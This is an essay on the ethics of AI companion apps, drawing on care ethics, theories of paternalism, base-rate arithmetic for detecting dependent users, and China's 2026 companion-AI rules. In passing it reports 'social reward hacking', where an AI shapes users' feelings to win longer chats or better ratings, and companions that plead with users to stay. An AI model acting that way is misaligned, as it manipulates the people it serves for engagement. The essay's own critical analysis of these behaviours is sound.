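According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, care ethics emerged in the 1980s, mostly through the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings, who both accused traditional moral theories of male bias. It starts from relationships between particular people, many of which are unequal, while rival theories tend to start from rights or principles that hold between equals.

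In *The caring relation in teaching*, Noddings (2012) describes the steps of a caring encounter. The carer first attends to the other person and tries to take in what he is going through. She then feels her energy moving towards his needs, and she responds. Finally, he shows that he has received her care, perhaps only by nodding or getting on with his work. Noddings holds that there is no caring relation without this last step, however hard the carer tried.

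Noddings distinguishes the needs a person expresses from those that others assume he has. Suppose a pupil tells his teacher that he hates school, especially mathematics, which the school assumes he needs. A caring teacher puts the lesson aside for a while and talks with him about other things. Once he trusts her, she may win his cooperation, or they may agree that he could reasonably take another path. A teacher who presses on with the lesson and says he will thank her one day may be conscientious, but she has not established a caring relation with him.

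Tronto (2010), in *Creating Caring Institutions*, divides care into four phases: recognising a need, taking responsibility for meeting it, doing the work, and judging how well the work met the need. Ruth's device does some of the work by talking to her. It may also record that she asks for her husband mostly at dusk, but if nobody has agreed to act on that record, the second phase is missing. Tronto complains that institutions have names for those who give and receive care but not for those who should notice needs and take responsibility, so workers who lack the means to do better are blamed for poor care. The people responsible are even easier to overlook when the worker is a device.

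The philosopher Eva Kittay has a daughter, Sesha, who cannot speak or walk unaided and relies on others for everything. Kittay's *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability* (2011) describes care as labour, an attitude and a virtue. Labour without the attitude is not good care, because the carer will not be open enough to the other person to understand what they need. Kittay calls the labour of looking after people who cannot manage alone "dependency work", and argues that supporting it is one of the main purposes of society.

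She also refuses to treat dependence as a failing. She cites Gilligan's interviews with schoolgirls, in which one girl understood dependence as the opposite of independence and another understood it as the opposite of isolation. Mira's friends may have the first meaning in mind when they worry about her dependence. Mira is thinking of the second, and wonders what is wrong with not being alone.

### Why it cuts both ways

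Care ethics can support refusing a request, because a carer responds to needs as well as to what people ask for. *Degrees of Care* (Bennett, 2023) quotes Noddings as accepting that a carer may refuse a request she finds unwise, as long as she still tries to support the relation. Kittay adds that a carer must refuse a request if it would involve her in something she knows to be immoral. So Mira's companion could decline to make the promise and still treat her as a good carer would, if it kept talking to her and addressed whatever made her ask.

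But care ethics also counts against fixed limits. A companion that shuts down at ten every night for every user is based on an assumption about what users need. Tronto thinks any institution that presumes needs are fixed is likely to do harm. She describes a frail woman who refuses to move into assisted living because the homes near her do not allow pets, so she would lose her dog. A shutdown at ten might help Mira sleep, but it would leave a widower who wakes at three with nobody to talk to.

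Detecting users' needs automatically would not necessarily solve this. In *Caring in education*, Noddings describes a carer's attention as receptive and contrasts it with diagnosis, which measures a person against an ideal fixed in advance. A program that scored Mira's messages for signs of dependence would be diagnosing her. The score might be useful, but it would not show what the promise meant to her.

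Kittay goes furthest in giving authority to the person in care. In *The completion of care as taking up of another's actions as care*, an interview with Potma, she describes a carer, Peggy, who was trying to get Sesha to do exercises that a therapist had recommended. Sesha paid no attention. Peggy followed her eyes and saw that she was watching a leaf fall. Kittay concludes that an action becomes care only when the other person takes it up as care, which includes endorsing it in some way. She says that if parents tell themselves a child will thank them later, as they often do, and the child never does, perhaps what they did wasn't care. By this test, a time limit that Mira resented for years would not have been care, even if she slept better.

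Bennett thinks this is too strict. A patient in a coma can recover from pneumonia without knowing that anyone treated it, and care that someone fails to recognise may be worse and still be care. Engster (2026), in *Does Care Need Completing?*, argues that Kittay's test neither reliably separates good care from bad nor protects people from paternalistic abuse. He prefers an objective standard adapted from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who held roughly that what is good for someone is what a person who cared about them would have reason to want for them. Engster adds that good care must be attentive, responsive and respectful.

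Engster's doubt about reliability is more serious for AI, because a companion can be very good at producing the response that is supposed to show successful care. In their paper on socioaffective alignment, Kirk and colleagues call one form of this "social reward hacking". An AI uses social cues to shape what a user wants and perceives, which gets it longer conversations or better ratings while harming the user's long-term well-being. They compare it to a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. A nurse can also flatter a patient into gratitude, but she has not been trained on the approval of thousands of people. Mira's pleasure is therefore weaker evidence of good care when her companion causes it than when a nurse does. Her anger at a new limit would be more informative, since nobody trained the companion to provoke it.

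Mengqi Shi describes a slower problem, the "authenticity paradox". The better an AI meets people's expressed emotional needs, the more they may adjust their expectations to what it offers, and the less able they may become to connect with other people. Shi believes this threatens relational autonomy, the ability to direct one's own life that people develop partly through their relationships with others. A companion could respect every choice Daniel makes and still weaken the relationships that help him choose well.

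Shi argues for the paradox but does not test whether it occurs, and the follow-up survey of Character.AI users found only a tiny association of this kind. Still, Shi makes a good proposal to measure "relational capacity", in which a company would track whether long-term users keep, gain or lose human relationships, as well as how much they use the product. The company would then have some evidence about users' needs that did not come from their ratings of the AI.

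### Rules for nurses, befrienders and therapists

The code of the Nursing and Midwifery Council, which regulates nurses in the UK, requires them to keep clear professional boundaries with the people in their care, including former patients, and to refuse all but the most trivial gifts. A nurse can be warm, but she should not date a patient, borrow money from him or make him her confidant. He is ill and depends on her, so he may find it hard to say no. A personal stake could also distort her judgement, and other patients might get less of her time. Boundaries also protect the nurse, who has a life outside work and cannot be available to everyone who would like her company.

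The last of these reasons does not apply to an AI, which has no private life. The concern that other users might miss out also matters little, because a long conversation with Mira takes almost nothing away from them. But Mira may find it as hard to refuse her companion as a patient does to refuse a nurse, and the company's commercial interest could distort the companion's behaviour much as a personal stake would distort the nurse's. An app that invited Mira to buy her companion presents would do what the code forbids nurses to do. The case against confiding in patients is even stronger for an AI. A nurse who talks about her troubles risks making the patient feel responsible for her, and an AI that did the same would create that risk with troubles that are not real.

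However, the code suits Ruth's device much better than Mira's companion app. Mira did not sign up for a nurse, and the code rules out romance, which many companion apps sell. A company that followed all of it would have to close the app or turn it into a different product.

A volunteer befriender is the closest human equivalent to Daniel's companion. Charities pair volunteers with isolated people, often for about an hour a week. They commonly ask volunteers to keep to agreed times, not to lend money or give out their home address, to tell a coordinator if something worries them, and to explain at the start how the arrangement might end.

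The weekly hour exists largely because volunteers are scarce and have jobs. Those reasons don't apply to Daniel's companion, so they don't justify giving it the same limit. A better rule to copy is the one about the coordinator, who can step in if the volunteer gives bad advice or the person's health gets worse. Daniel's companion has no coordinator, and adding one would be difficult, since Daniel may confide in the companion because he believes no other person will find out.

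Therapists have the most explicit duties about dependence. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to end therapy when it becomes reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed by it. An earlier American Counseling Association code included a duty to avoid fostering dependent relationships. Clients may still rely heavily on a therapist for a time, and some kinds of therapy use that attachment, but the therapist should be helping them to manage without her.

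This duty does not depend on the therapist getting tired or having a private life. It also addresses a conflict of interest, since a therapist loses income when a client recovers. It should therefore apply to any AI that its makers sell as a treatment. It applies less clearly to Daniel's companion, which may simply be good company, because a friend has no duty to make himself unnecessary. The companion still seems to have a weaker duty not to make Daniel less able to do without it.

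### Why not be someone's only one?

A human carer who discovers that she is someone's only relationship will usually try to help him find others, because she will go on holiday, fall ill or change jobs. He is also at risk while she is there, because if she treats him badly, nobody else will notice, and he may be afraid to complain in case he loses her.

If Mira gives up her friends for the sake of her AI companion, she would have nobody with whom to check what it tells her about herself or her family. The company can also change the companion or close it down. These are good reasons for the companion not to encourage her if she says she is doing this.

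A carer's objection to being somebody's whole world is not a direct reason for the companion to refuse Mira's request that it promise to have nobody else. She wants to be the companion's only one, which is different from wanting it to be her only one. It could make the promise, and she could still have lunch with her sister every Sunday. The objection applies only to the second wish, although the two often occur together and granting one might strengthen the other.

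A better objection is that the promise would be false or empty. In the film *Her*, a lonely man called Theodore falls in love with Samantha, an AI operating system, then learns that she is talking to thousands of other people. Symons and Sanwoolu, in *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts?*, use the story to argue that human love is valuable partly because humans are limited. Someone who commits to a partner gives up other ways of spending a finite life, whereas Samantha gives up nothing. On this view, a companion's promise would be worth little even if it were true, because the company could make the same promise to a million users without having to choose between them.

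Some users, like the one whose post appears in *'My Dataset of Love'*, reply that each instance is separate and so each bond is unique. They have a point, since Mira's companion could truthfully tell her that nobody else shares their history and, if the company handles data that way, that what she has told it affects only its conversations with her. It should also tell her that the same underlying model talks to many people and that the company decides how long it remains available. It could add that it has not been waiting for her while she was out, but it could not truthfully say that it had turned others down for her.

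Mira wants to be chosen, so an explanation of how the company stores her data is unlikely to console her, though it might satisfy someone who was merely curious. In Noddings's terms, the companion would have refused her request but would still owe her a response to the need behind it. It can ask what she is afraid of losing. But if she needs someone to prefer her to other people, the companion cannot meet that need and would mislead her by pretending to.

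If Mira and the companion write a romance in which the lovers promise to be exclusive, the promise is part of the story and deceives nobody. *CompanionSafe* penalises companions that fail to reaffirm an agreed exclusivity. That may make sense for users who treat the relationship as fiction, but it makes less sense for Mira, who asks about exclusivity because she needs the answer to be true outside the story.

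A company could try to make the promise true by building limits into the companion. Symons and Sanwoolu consider a cap on how many relationships it can have, a fixed lifespan, and "emotional energy" that runs down and recovers. They doubt that these limits would be enough for a real relationship. A companion that served only Mira would have no one else, but the company would have arranged this, and the companion would not have chosen her over anyone. Artificial energy would also be easy to abuse, since the company could charge her to restore it.

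### Do a carer's duties reduce to preferences?

Perhaps the duties of a role are just a summary of what people want. On this view, therapists should not foster dependence because clients would not want to become dependent if they thought about it. The standard is reflective endorsement, meaning the approval a person would give to a wish or habit after calm, informed thought.

Kirk and colleagues partly adopt this standard. They want systems that help users recognise patterns in the relationship that they "would not reflectively endorse" if they were aware of them. In their view, an AI might challenge what a user wants now by offering information and sound arguments, if she is looking for that kind of help. But they also appeal to basic psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of belonging). A person could have those needs without endorsing them, so Kirk and colleagues'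 account does not rest on endorsement alone.

Another version is based on what users, families and carers would agree on, much as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards for a role. Shi explains that agreement may be hard to reach because users may value a companion for being comforting and always available, while their families may worry about dependence and want the companion to encourage human contact. Designers work towards measurable goals, such as engagement and satisfaction.

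The rival view is that a carer's duties hold whether or not the person in care would ever endorse them. Engster's objective standard fits this view well. In most cases the two views lead to the same conclusion. Mira, for example, has tried and failed to cut down, so on both views her companion should not make cutting down harder.

To separate them, suppose Mira gives up the companion for three months. She sleeps well, reads the research on heavy use and talks it over with a therapist. Then she decides she wants the companion back as her only close relationship. Her sister has always been kind, but Mira finds her tiring, so she asks the companion to talk her out of phoning her sister whenever she thinks of it. A year later she still approves of the arrangement. A human carer who agreed to this would be helping to isolate a client, and could expect to lose her job.

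Someone who thinks a carer's duties depend only on what the person would endorse on reflection has two options. One is to accept that the companion should do as Mira asks, because she has passed every reasonable test of reflection. The duty not to isolate people was then only a good guess about what they want, and a human carer with a client like Mira would do nothing wrong by helping her. The other option is to insist that Mira cannot have reflected properly, since nobody who had would want this. But "what she would endorse" then means what she ought to want, so this option relies on an objective standard without acknowledging it.

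Defenders of role duties, too, have to accept that the companion would be refusing the settled and informed wish of a competent adult because of a standard she rejects, in a role she never asked it to fill. By Kittay's test, that refusal would not be care. Defenders also need to explain why anyone should trust the standard, given how often carers have been wrong about what people need. Kittay quotes a British organisation of disabled people which complained that the supposed need to be "looked after" had turned many of them into passive recipients of professional help.

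Ruth's care home tests the joint version, on which a carer's duties are whatever the people involved jointly prefer. Suppose Ruth is content to spend her evenings with the device, her daughter is relieved to visit less, and the staff are glad of the time. Everyone prefers that nobody looks in on her after six, so on this view the home has no duty to send anyone. A defender could reply that the agreement has to be fair, and that Ruth is in no position to bargain. This is a good reply, but it makes the duty depend on fairness as well as preferences. Someone who believes the home must send a person anyway has to overrule the preferences of everyone involved, including Ruth.

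Part of this dispute is resolved if some role duties limit what a carer may do without implying a judgement about what is best for a particular client. A nurse may not date a patient even if they would have been happy together. She is badly placed to tell which romances would turn out well, and all her patients need to be able to trust her. A companion is worse placed than the nurse, because it hears only Mira's side and its maker may profit if it misjudges her. A developer could therefore stop its companions from talking anyone out of phoning their family, without deciding whether Mira is right about her sister. Mira might endorse that as a general rule and regret it only in her own case.

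This position seems the most defensible, and it keeps some connection between duties and preferences, but it justifies only a few refusals. The companion would decline to help isolate her but would still talk to her every evening, and she would remain free not to phone.

### If an AI cannot care

Some philosophers would object that an AI cannot have a carer's duties because it cannot care about anyone. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, accept that an AI cannot care about its users, and add that users cannot sensibly be friends to it. Friends want each other to do well for the other's sake, which makes sense only if each has a good of their own. A camel has such a good, since eating cacti is good for it whatever anybody wants from camels, whereas changing a car's oil is good for the car only because people want it to run. Lott and Hasselberger think that today's AI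 companions, like cars, have no good of their own.

Lott and Hasselberger imagine a chatbot called Lamentbot, which plays a character in despair so that therapists can practise responding with compassion. The software may be working perfectly when the character sounds most miserable, so what is good for the software is different from what would be good for the character. This matters for a user who stays up late because she thinks her AI companion will be sad if she leaves. If they are right, the sadness belongs to a character, and she isn't neglecting anyone by going to bed.

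Symons and Sanwoolu reach a similar conclusion from the obligations of close relationships. For example, a parent has a duty to favour her own child, and someone without that duty would hardly be a parent. They imagine a Parentbot that treats each of its many "children" as its favourite. It cannot favour them all when they compete for the same thing.

Symons and Sanwoolu also argue that AI cannot balance different kinds of value as people do, because training optimises a single number. This second argument is weaker. Evolution favoured whatever left more descendants, and it still produced people who care about fairness, beauty and their friends, so training on a single measure does not show that the resulting system can consider only one thing. Symons and Sanwoolu accept that isolated people who cannot get human company will probably be better off with an AI, and they do not want to take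 companions away from everyone.

A carer's duties may still apply to an AI that can be neither a friend nor a parent. A nurse has duties to a patient who cares nothing for her, so these duties don't depend on whether Mira can be a friend to her companion. They can also fall on the people who make and run the AI. If a hospital alarm fails, the hospital is at fault, even though the alarm could not care about patients. In terms of Tronto's phases of care, a company can look for users' needs, take responsibility for them and check the results, even though software talks to the users.

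Chadha-Sridhar (2026) argues in *Why Do We Owe Duties to Care?* that everyone has a natural duty to care, which is triggered by particular ties, such as someone's dependence on them. This gives a reason to reject a defence the company might offer, that it sells entertainment and never agreed to look after anyone. Chadha-Sridhar rejects the common theory that people owe care because they have voluntarily relied on the care of others, since some people never accepted such help voluntarily. The theory also implies that a healthy man who has rarely needed help owes less than a sick one, which seems backwards. The argument is about people, and extending it to companies takes a further step, though Goodin's principle about vulnerability lends some support. If that step is sound, a company cannot escape the duty by disclaiming it in its terms of service.

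The provider, however, cannot easily supply the attitude Kittay considers essential. Its staff may want users to do well, but none has met Mira. They can make sure that the companion is honest with her, lets her leave and does not turn her against her family. The software may detect a change in her mood sooner than a busy nurse would. But if the companion tells Mira that it cares about her, nobody at the company can make that true by caring about her on its behalf. Ruth is better placed because her care home can send someone who knows her to sit with her for an hour.

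## The objection from paternalism

A company that accepts a carer's duties can easily start to run its users' lives, and Daniel could object to that even if the company meant well. He is an adult who spends his evenings in his own flat and harms nobody. His neighbour watches football every night, and no one asks whether he has thought it through. If Daniel had a dozen friends, people would see talking to his companion until midnight as a hobby. If being lonely meant losing the right to decide how he spends his evenings, the people with the least company would also have the least freedom.

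John Stuart Mill gave the objection its classic form in *On Liberty* (1859). Society may coerce someone to prevent harm to others, but the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin points out that these are two separate claims. Almost everyone accepts the first, but the second is the one that protects Daniel. Mill defended it partly by arguing that even an ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong and are easy to misapply even when they are right. A developer who writes one rule for millions of users has to rely on the same kind of presumptions.

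Refusing Daniel might also weaken the independence it was meant to protect. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that it could disempower people, for instance by leading them to make value judgements that are not their own. The paper warns that an AI that substitutes its values for the user's risks disempowering them, even if its intentions are good. A companion that acted on its own view of how much friendship should matter to Daniel would be substituting its values for his. It would also be open to the charge of condescension that critics make against the idea of adaptive preference.

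Mill did, however, think people could offer a man advice, and even press it on him, as long as he remained the final judge. Daniel's companion could therefore tell him it thinks he should see more people, and then go on talking to him.

### Voluntary enough

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), someone acts paternalistically if they interfere with a person's liberty or autonomy without that person's consent, and only because they think it will be good for that person. Soft paternalism interferes only with choices that are not sufficiently voluntary, while hard paternalism interferes with voluntary ones too. Mill gave the example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the man then says he knows the bridge is unsafe and means to cross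 anyway, a soft paternalist lets him go, but a hard paternalist may keep holding him back.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism, at least as a reason for criminal laws. According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg thought a choice could be less voluntary if the person was under duress, was mistaken about a relevant fact, reasoned badly, was too upset to think clearly or had not considered the matter carefully. Hardly any choice is free of all these faults, so Feinberg asked only whether it was voluntary enough. He set a higher standard when the possible harm was greater or harder to reverse.

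Daniel's request for another hour easily meets this standard. Nobody is threatening him, he knows what the companion is, and one evening is unlikely to do him lasting harm. Isolation limits his options, but he can choose between them with a clear head. His requests at two in the morning are more doubtful. Mill made an exception for people in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents them from reflecting, and someone five hours into a conversation might be in one. But that would justify only interrupting Daniel to ask whether he meant to stay up this late, and the companion should accept his answer.

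Mira may be asking for a promise because she wrongly thinks the companion could turn others down for her. A soft paternalist would tell her the truth. Her late-night requests for more time are harder to classify. She makes them after trying to stop, and the companion adds pressure if it pleads with her to stay. Of all Daniel's and Mira's requests, these are the hardest to count as voluntary enough.

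A soft paternalist can't justify overriding Mira's choices just by showing that she will probably regret them. Arneson gives the example of young people who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, although they know that older smokers tend to regret it. If their choice is voluntary enough when they make it, their later regret gives a soft paternalist no reason to stop them.

Ruth asks for her husband because she mistakenly believes he is alive, and she can't retain the correction. Soft paternalism therefore allows others not to do what she asks, but it doesn't settle what they should do instead. It also doesn't apply to all her choices, since she may still have capacity for other decisions.

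Under Feinberg's threshold, a slight drop in how voluntary Mira's choice is can turn the harm to her from no reason to interfere into one that counts in full. This is odd, because she may barely have changed from one day to the next. *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018) examines other ways to draw the line and concludes that most opposition to paternalism depends on having such a line.

Arneson rejects the absolute ban on hard paternalism. A seat belt law and a theocracy that dictates every important choice are both paternalistic, but the seat belt law hardly affects anyone's control over their life. He thinks it is fanatical to rule out a slight interference that would do someone enormous good. He seems right, but his argument doesn't justify refusing Daniel his hour. The evidence that the hour harms Daniel is weak, and his evenings with the companion are most of the company he has, so a hard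 paternalist should also allow it. At most, Arneson's argument might support a short pause before Mira's fifth hour.

### Whether a refusal is paternalistic

A companion that declines to talk to Daniel may be acting paternalistically, even though it doesn't confine him and may not seem to interfere with his liberty. People turn down each other's requests every day, and Mill thought we were entitled to avoid people whose habits we dislike. But he treated this as part of living our own lives, and the companion has no private life. If it stops talking at eleven, the reason is probably something its developer believes about Daniel.

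Seana Shiffrin's account of paternalism covers refusals of help. On her view, someone is paternalistic if she puts her own judgement in place of another person's, on a matter that is his to decide, because she thinks hers is better. Suppose a man asks a friend to help him put up some shelves. She can say no because she is busy without being paternalistic. But if she says no because she thinks he relies on people too much and ought to learn, she is being paternalistic and insults him by distrusting his judgement, even though she never owed him any help.

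A court that refuses to assist exploitation need not distrust the victim's judgement, and a company that refuses to sell Mira exclusivity need not distrust hers. To find out whether it does, we can ask what would change its mind. If it would sell to her once she proved that she understood the offer and had thought it over, then it was refusing out of distrust. If it would still refuse, the refusal is not paternalistic in Shiffrin's sense. (A company that refuses only because it fears a lawsuit isn't paternalistic either, but it deserves little credit.)

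This defence covers only the exploitative part of the service. If Daniel pays a flat fee and asks for another hour, the company can talk to him without exploiting him, so refusing for his own good would be paternalistic. Lawmakers don't escape the objection by regulating the seller instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "impure paternalism" for laws that restrict one group to protect another, such as a ban on making cigarettes that is meant to protect willing smokers. Mill offered a different reason for regulating sellers. He thought drink sellers' interest in encouraging drunkenness was "a real evil" that justified restricting them, but not banning the sale of drink. He could not decide whether the law should allow people to run gambling houses.

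If Daniel had ten friends, one of them declining to talk tonight would hardly matter. But when the AI is his only company, its refusal largely decides how he spends the evening, much as a ban would. He could open a rival app, but it would not know him. A company that objects to its own terms therefore has another reason to change them and let the AI keep talking to him.

### Novels, pets, prayer and television

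People would object if a librarian refused to lend a widower his fourth novel of the week because he ought to be out meeting people. Nobody limits how long a lonely woman may talk to her dog, pray or watch television. These activities can take as much time away from friends as an AI companion can. If that doesn't justify limiting them, it doesn't justify limiting companions. Governments do restrict alcohol and gambling, but there is much better evidence that those cause serious harm.

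In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) argue that people engage with chatbots much as they engage with characters in fiction. They build on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory that fiction works like a children's game of make-believe. A novel or a film is a prop that guides what people imagine, so a viewer can be frightened by snakes on a screen without believing that anyone is in danger. Many companion users describe something similar. One woman compared using her companion to reading romance books, which people enjoy although they know the stories aren't true. The wishes of users like her don't rest on a mistake about what the companion is.

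The paper's title alludes to Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, a 1774 novel whose hero kills himself. Reports of suicides among young men increased after it appeared, so even a printed book may do harm. But a novel ends, and once this one was published, Goethe could not see how a particular reader was responding or change the book for them. Video games respond to the player within rules that their developers set, and most have natural stopping points. A chatbot and its user make up a story together, about anything, including the user's own life, and it can go on for as long as the user keeps chatting. Voinea and colleagues mention Ayrin, a woman who had ChatGPT play a boyfriend called Leo. She chose his personality, but the chatbot gave him two other lovers.

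Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction, because the design weakens the barrier between the story and real life. The conversation looks like an exchange of text messages with a friend and has no chapter breaks. A chatbot may also say how much it missed the user yesterday, which appeals to people's expectation of give and take. They presume that companies choose such features for commercial reasons.

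None of these differences is unique to AI. A dog responds to its owner, a soap opera can run for decades, and people who pray usually believe that someone is listening. It is more unusual for all this to come from a company that can watch what keeps each person there and adjust the product accordingly, which a novelist can't do. The comparison therefore doesn't justify everything companies do, and Voinea and colleagues conclude that companies are morally responsible for harms they can foresee and have the means to reduce. But it still works as a defence of Daniel, who may find a story that responds to him better company than one that doesn't. A designer could give him easy stopping points, like the ends of chapters, and let him continue if he wants to.

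### Finding the users who are dependent

Voinea and colleagues also suggest that time limits may be appropriate for users at heightened risk. Someone would first have to identify those users. Suppose 1% of users are harmfully dependent, and a detector has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of the dependent users) and 90% specificity (it correctly leaves 90% of the others alone). The share of flagged users who really are dependent is

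*p* = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

Among 100,000 users, 1,000 are dependent. The detector flags 900 of them, but it also flags 9,900 of the other 99,000. Although it classifies 90% of users correctly, only about 8% of the people it flags are dependent.

The true rate may be lower than 1%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" to it. The rate may be higher on companion apps. Nguyen and colleagues found dependency that they counted as a harm in six of their 114 conversations (5.3%). The table shows how the same detector would perform at each rate, per 100,000 users.

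| Assumed rate | Dependent users | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged users who are dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% (OpenAI) | 150 | 135 | 9,985 | 1.3% |
| 1% (example) | 1,000 | 900 | 9,900 | 8.3% |
| 5.3% (Nguyen and colleagues) | 5,263 | 4,737 | 9,474 | 33% |

Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. At OpenAI's rate, about 1.2 million of them would show heightened attachment. The detector would flag about 81 million people a week, 80 million of them wrongly.

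The figures from OpenAI and from Nguyen and colleagues do not quite fit the calculation, because heightened attachment is not the same as harmful dependence and the conversations came from volunteers. Other figures count conversations rather than people. The technology news site The Decoder reports that, in the Claude data, attachment appeared in one interaction in 1,200 and dependency in one in 2,500.

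Real detectors may also do worse than the one in the example. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. But one level can be the difference between mild dependency, which includes discomfort without the AI, and moderate dependency, which means distress and difficulty functioning. Anthropic gives "I can't get through my day without you" as a sign of dependency, but people also say this casually about things like coffee.

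Nguyen and colleagues tested their detectors on samples in which one message in five showed the behaviour they were looking for, and they caution that the results don't show how precise the detectors would be in ordinary use. In the full set of conversations, only about one user message in 70 showed emotional dependence. Suppose a detector caught 80% of such messages in the test, and 80% of its flags were correct. If it made errors at the same rate in the full set, fewer than one in five of its flags would be correct. (The real drop might be smaller, because the researchers deliberately included difficult examples in the test.)

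All these calculations require someone to identify who is dependent. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that current measures of AI dependence did not match whether participants considered themselves dependent. Correctly identifying a dependent user also doesn't determine how the AI should respond. According to OpenAI, clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

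A developer could wait for repeated signs of dependence. If 1% of users were dependent, requiring the detector to flag a user twice would raise the share of flagged users who were dependent from 8% to 45%, provided its errors were independent. The errors probably would not be independent, because someone who writes affectionately to everyone will set it off repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless recommend looking for recurring patterns and responding in stages. OpenAI describes related work on risks that become clear only over time, but that work focuses on self-harm and harm to others.

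How much error is acceptable depends on what happens to the people the system flags. Let *g* be the good a response does for a dependent user, and *c* its cost to someone flagged by mistake. The response does more good than harm if

*g* / *c* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

When *p* is 8.3%, a response has to help each dependent user more than 11 times as much as it harms each of the others. At OpenAI's rate, it has to help 74 times as much. Showing people how many hours they talked last week could meet even the higher threshold, because it does almost no harm. Ending Daniel's conversation early would deprive him of an evening's company, and closing his account might cause him grief. Evidence strong enough to justify showing the weekly total may be far too weak to justify either of these.

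A fixed limit for everyone removes the need for a detector, but it treats every user as if a detector had flagged them. Mill objected to cutting the number of beer-houses on much the same grounds, that it would inconvenience all customers because some drank too much. The calculation also leaves out the original objection that, even if the system is right about Mira, she is an adult with a say in how she spends her evenings.

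### Limits that users set for themselves

If Mira sets her own limit, nobody has to guess whether she is dependent, and holding her to it is not paternalistic in the usual sense because she has agreed to it. Feinberg thought that a person's authority over her own life includes the power to commit her later self. So if Mira asks for a limit on Sunday and tells the companion to ignore later requests for more, it can refuse her on Tuesday without replacing her judgement with its own.

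Mill set a limit to this power. He thought the law was right not to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because that person would give up all his future freedom. A daily limit on an app is far less serious, but the same concern counts against one that Mira could never lift, because she might lose her job or her sister in the month after she set it.

Gambling offers a model, since people in many countries can ask casinos or betting sites to exclude them. In Great Britain, the free service GAMSTOP blocks a person from all licensed gambling websites for a period she chooses, which must be at least six months, and she cannot cancel early. Operators must also stop sending her marketing.

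The evidence that self-exclusion works is encouraging but weak. A 2010 study by the psychologist Sarah Nelson and her colleagues followed up 113 people who had excluded themselves from Missouri's casinos four to ten years earlier. Most gambled less and had fewer gambling problems. Yet half of those who later tried to enter a Missouri casino succeeded, so the researchers suspected that signing up had helped more than the enforcement. The study had no comparison group, and people tend to sign up when things are at their worst, so many would probably have improved anyway. People who enrol have also already decided to stop, which most people with gambling problems never do.

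A limit for Mira should therefore be easy to set and slow to undo. If a request to lift it took effect only after 24 hours, she could still change her mind, but not on impulse late at night. The companion should not send her messages during that time saying it misses her. Her limit would be easier to evade than GAMSTOP, because she could open another chatbot in seconds. That may matter less than it seems if much of the benefit comes from deciding to set a limit. Researchers could test this by offering such limits to a randomly chosen half of the users who say they want to cut down.

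Daniel has not asked for a limit, but his app could offer him one when he signs up. It could even start with a limit that he could switch off. Such a default would be a "nudge", a way of arranging choices so that people are more likely to pick what is good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics worry that nudges may be manipulative, but this one would be in plain view and Daniel could remove it with a tap.

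Self-binding will not work for Ruth. Mira may resent on Tuesday a limit she set on Sunday, but she can remember why she set it. If Ruth set a limit after breakfast, she would probably have forgotten it by evening, and the device would seem to be refusing to talk to her for no reason.

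## What laws and developers' rules require

Few laws so far address limits that users set for themselves. Legislators have mostly told companies what to disclose, which tactics to avoid and whom to protect, while developers have written their own rules for how their models should respond. For Daniel, Mira and Ruth, it matters whether a rule restricts what they can have or only what a company may do to them, and whether a competent adult can decline its protection.

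### China's Interim Measures

China has gone furthest in regulating companion AI. Its internet regulator and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating and offer the public continuing emotional interaction (full text in Japanese translation by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa Partners, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they involve no such interaction.

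Two articles deal directly with dependence. Article 8 bars providers from catering to users so much that they cause emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. Article 10 bars them from making it a goal of the service to replace social interaction, control users psychologically or make them dependent. Both articles limit the company, on much the same ground as the argument from exploitation, so Daniel can still ask for another hour and the companion can still agree. He cannot waive either ban, but few people would want to let a company try to make them dependent.

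Mira's case is less clear. A companion that repeated its promise to her every night might be catering to her excessively, but the Measures do not define excessive catering. A cautious company might therefore refuse her request just to avoid the risk of breaking the rule.

Translators also differ on how the parts of Article 8 fit together. In City-Yuwa's version, catering to users breaks the rule only if it both induces dependence and damages real relationships. In Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), either effect is enough. The first reading would give the most isolated users the least protection. A company could make Daniel dependent without breaking the rule, because he has no friendships in his new city to damage.

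Article 18 requires providers to tell all users that they are dealing with an AI. If a provider finds signs of excessive dependence in a user, it must remind them prominently, for example in a pop-up window, that the conversation is AI-generated. It must also remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. In the full text, this two-hour reminder applies to everyone, although Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it as a duty towards dependent users only. Adults cannot opt out, but Daniel can dismiss the message and go on talking, so it hardly limits his wish.

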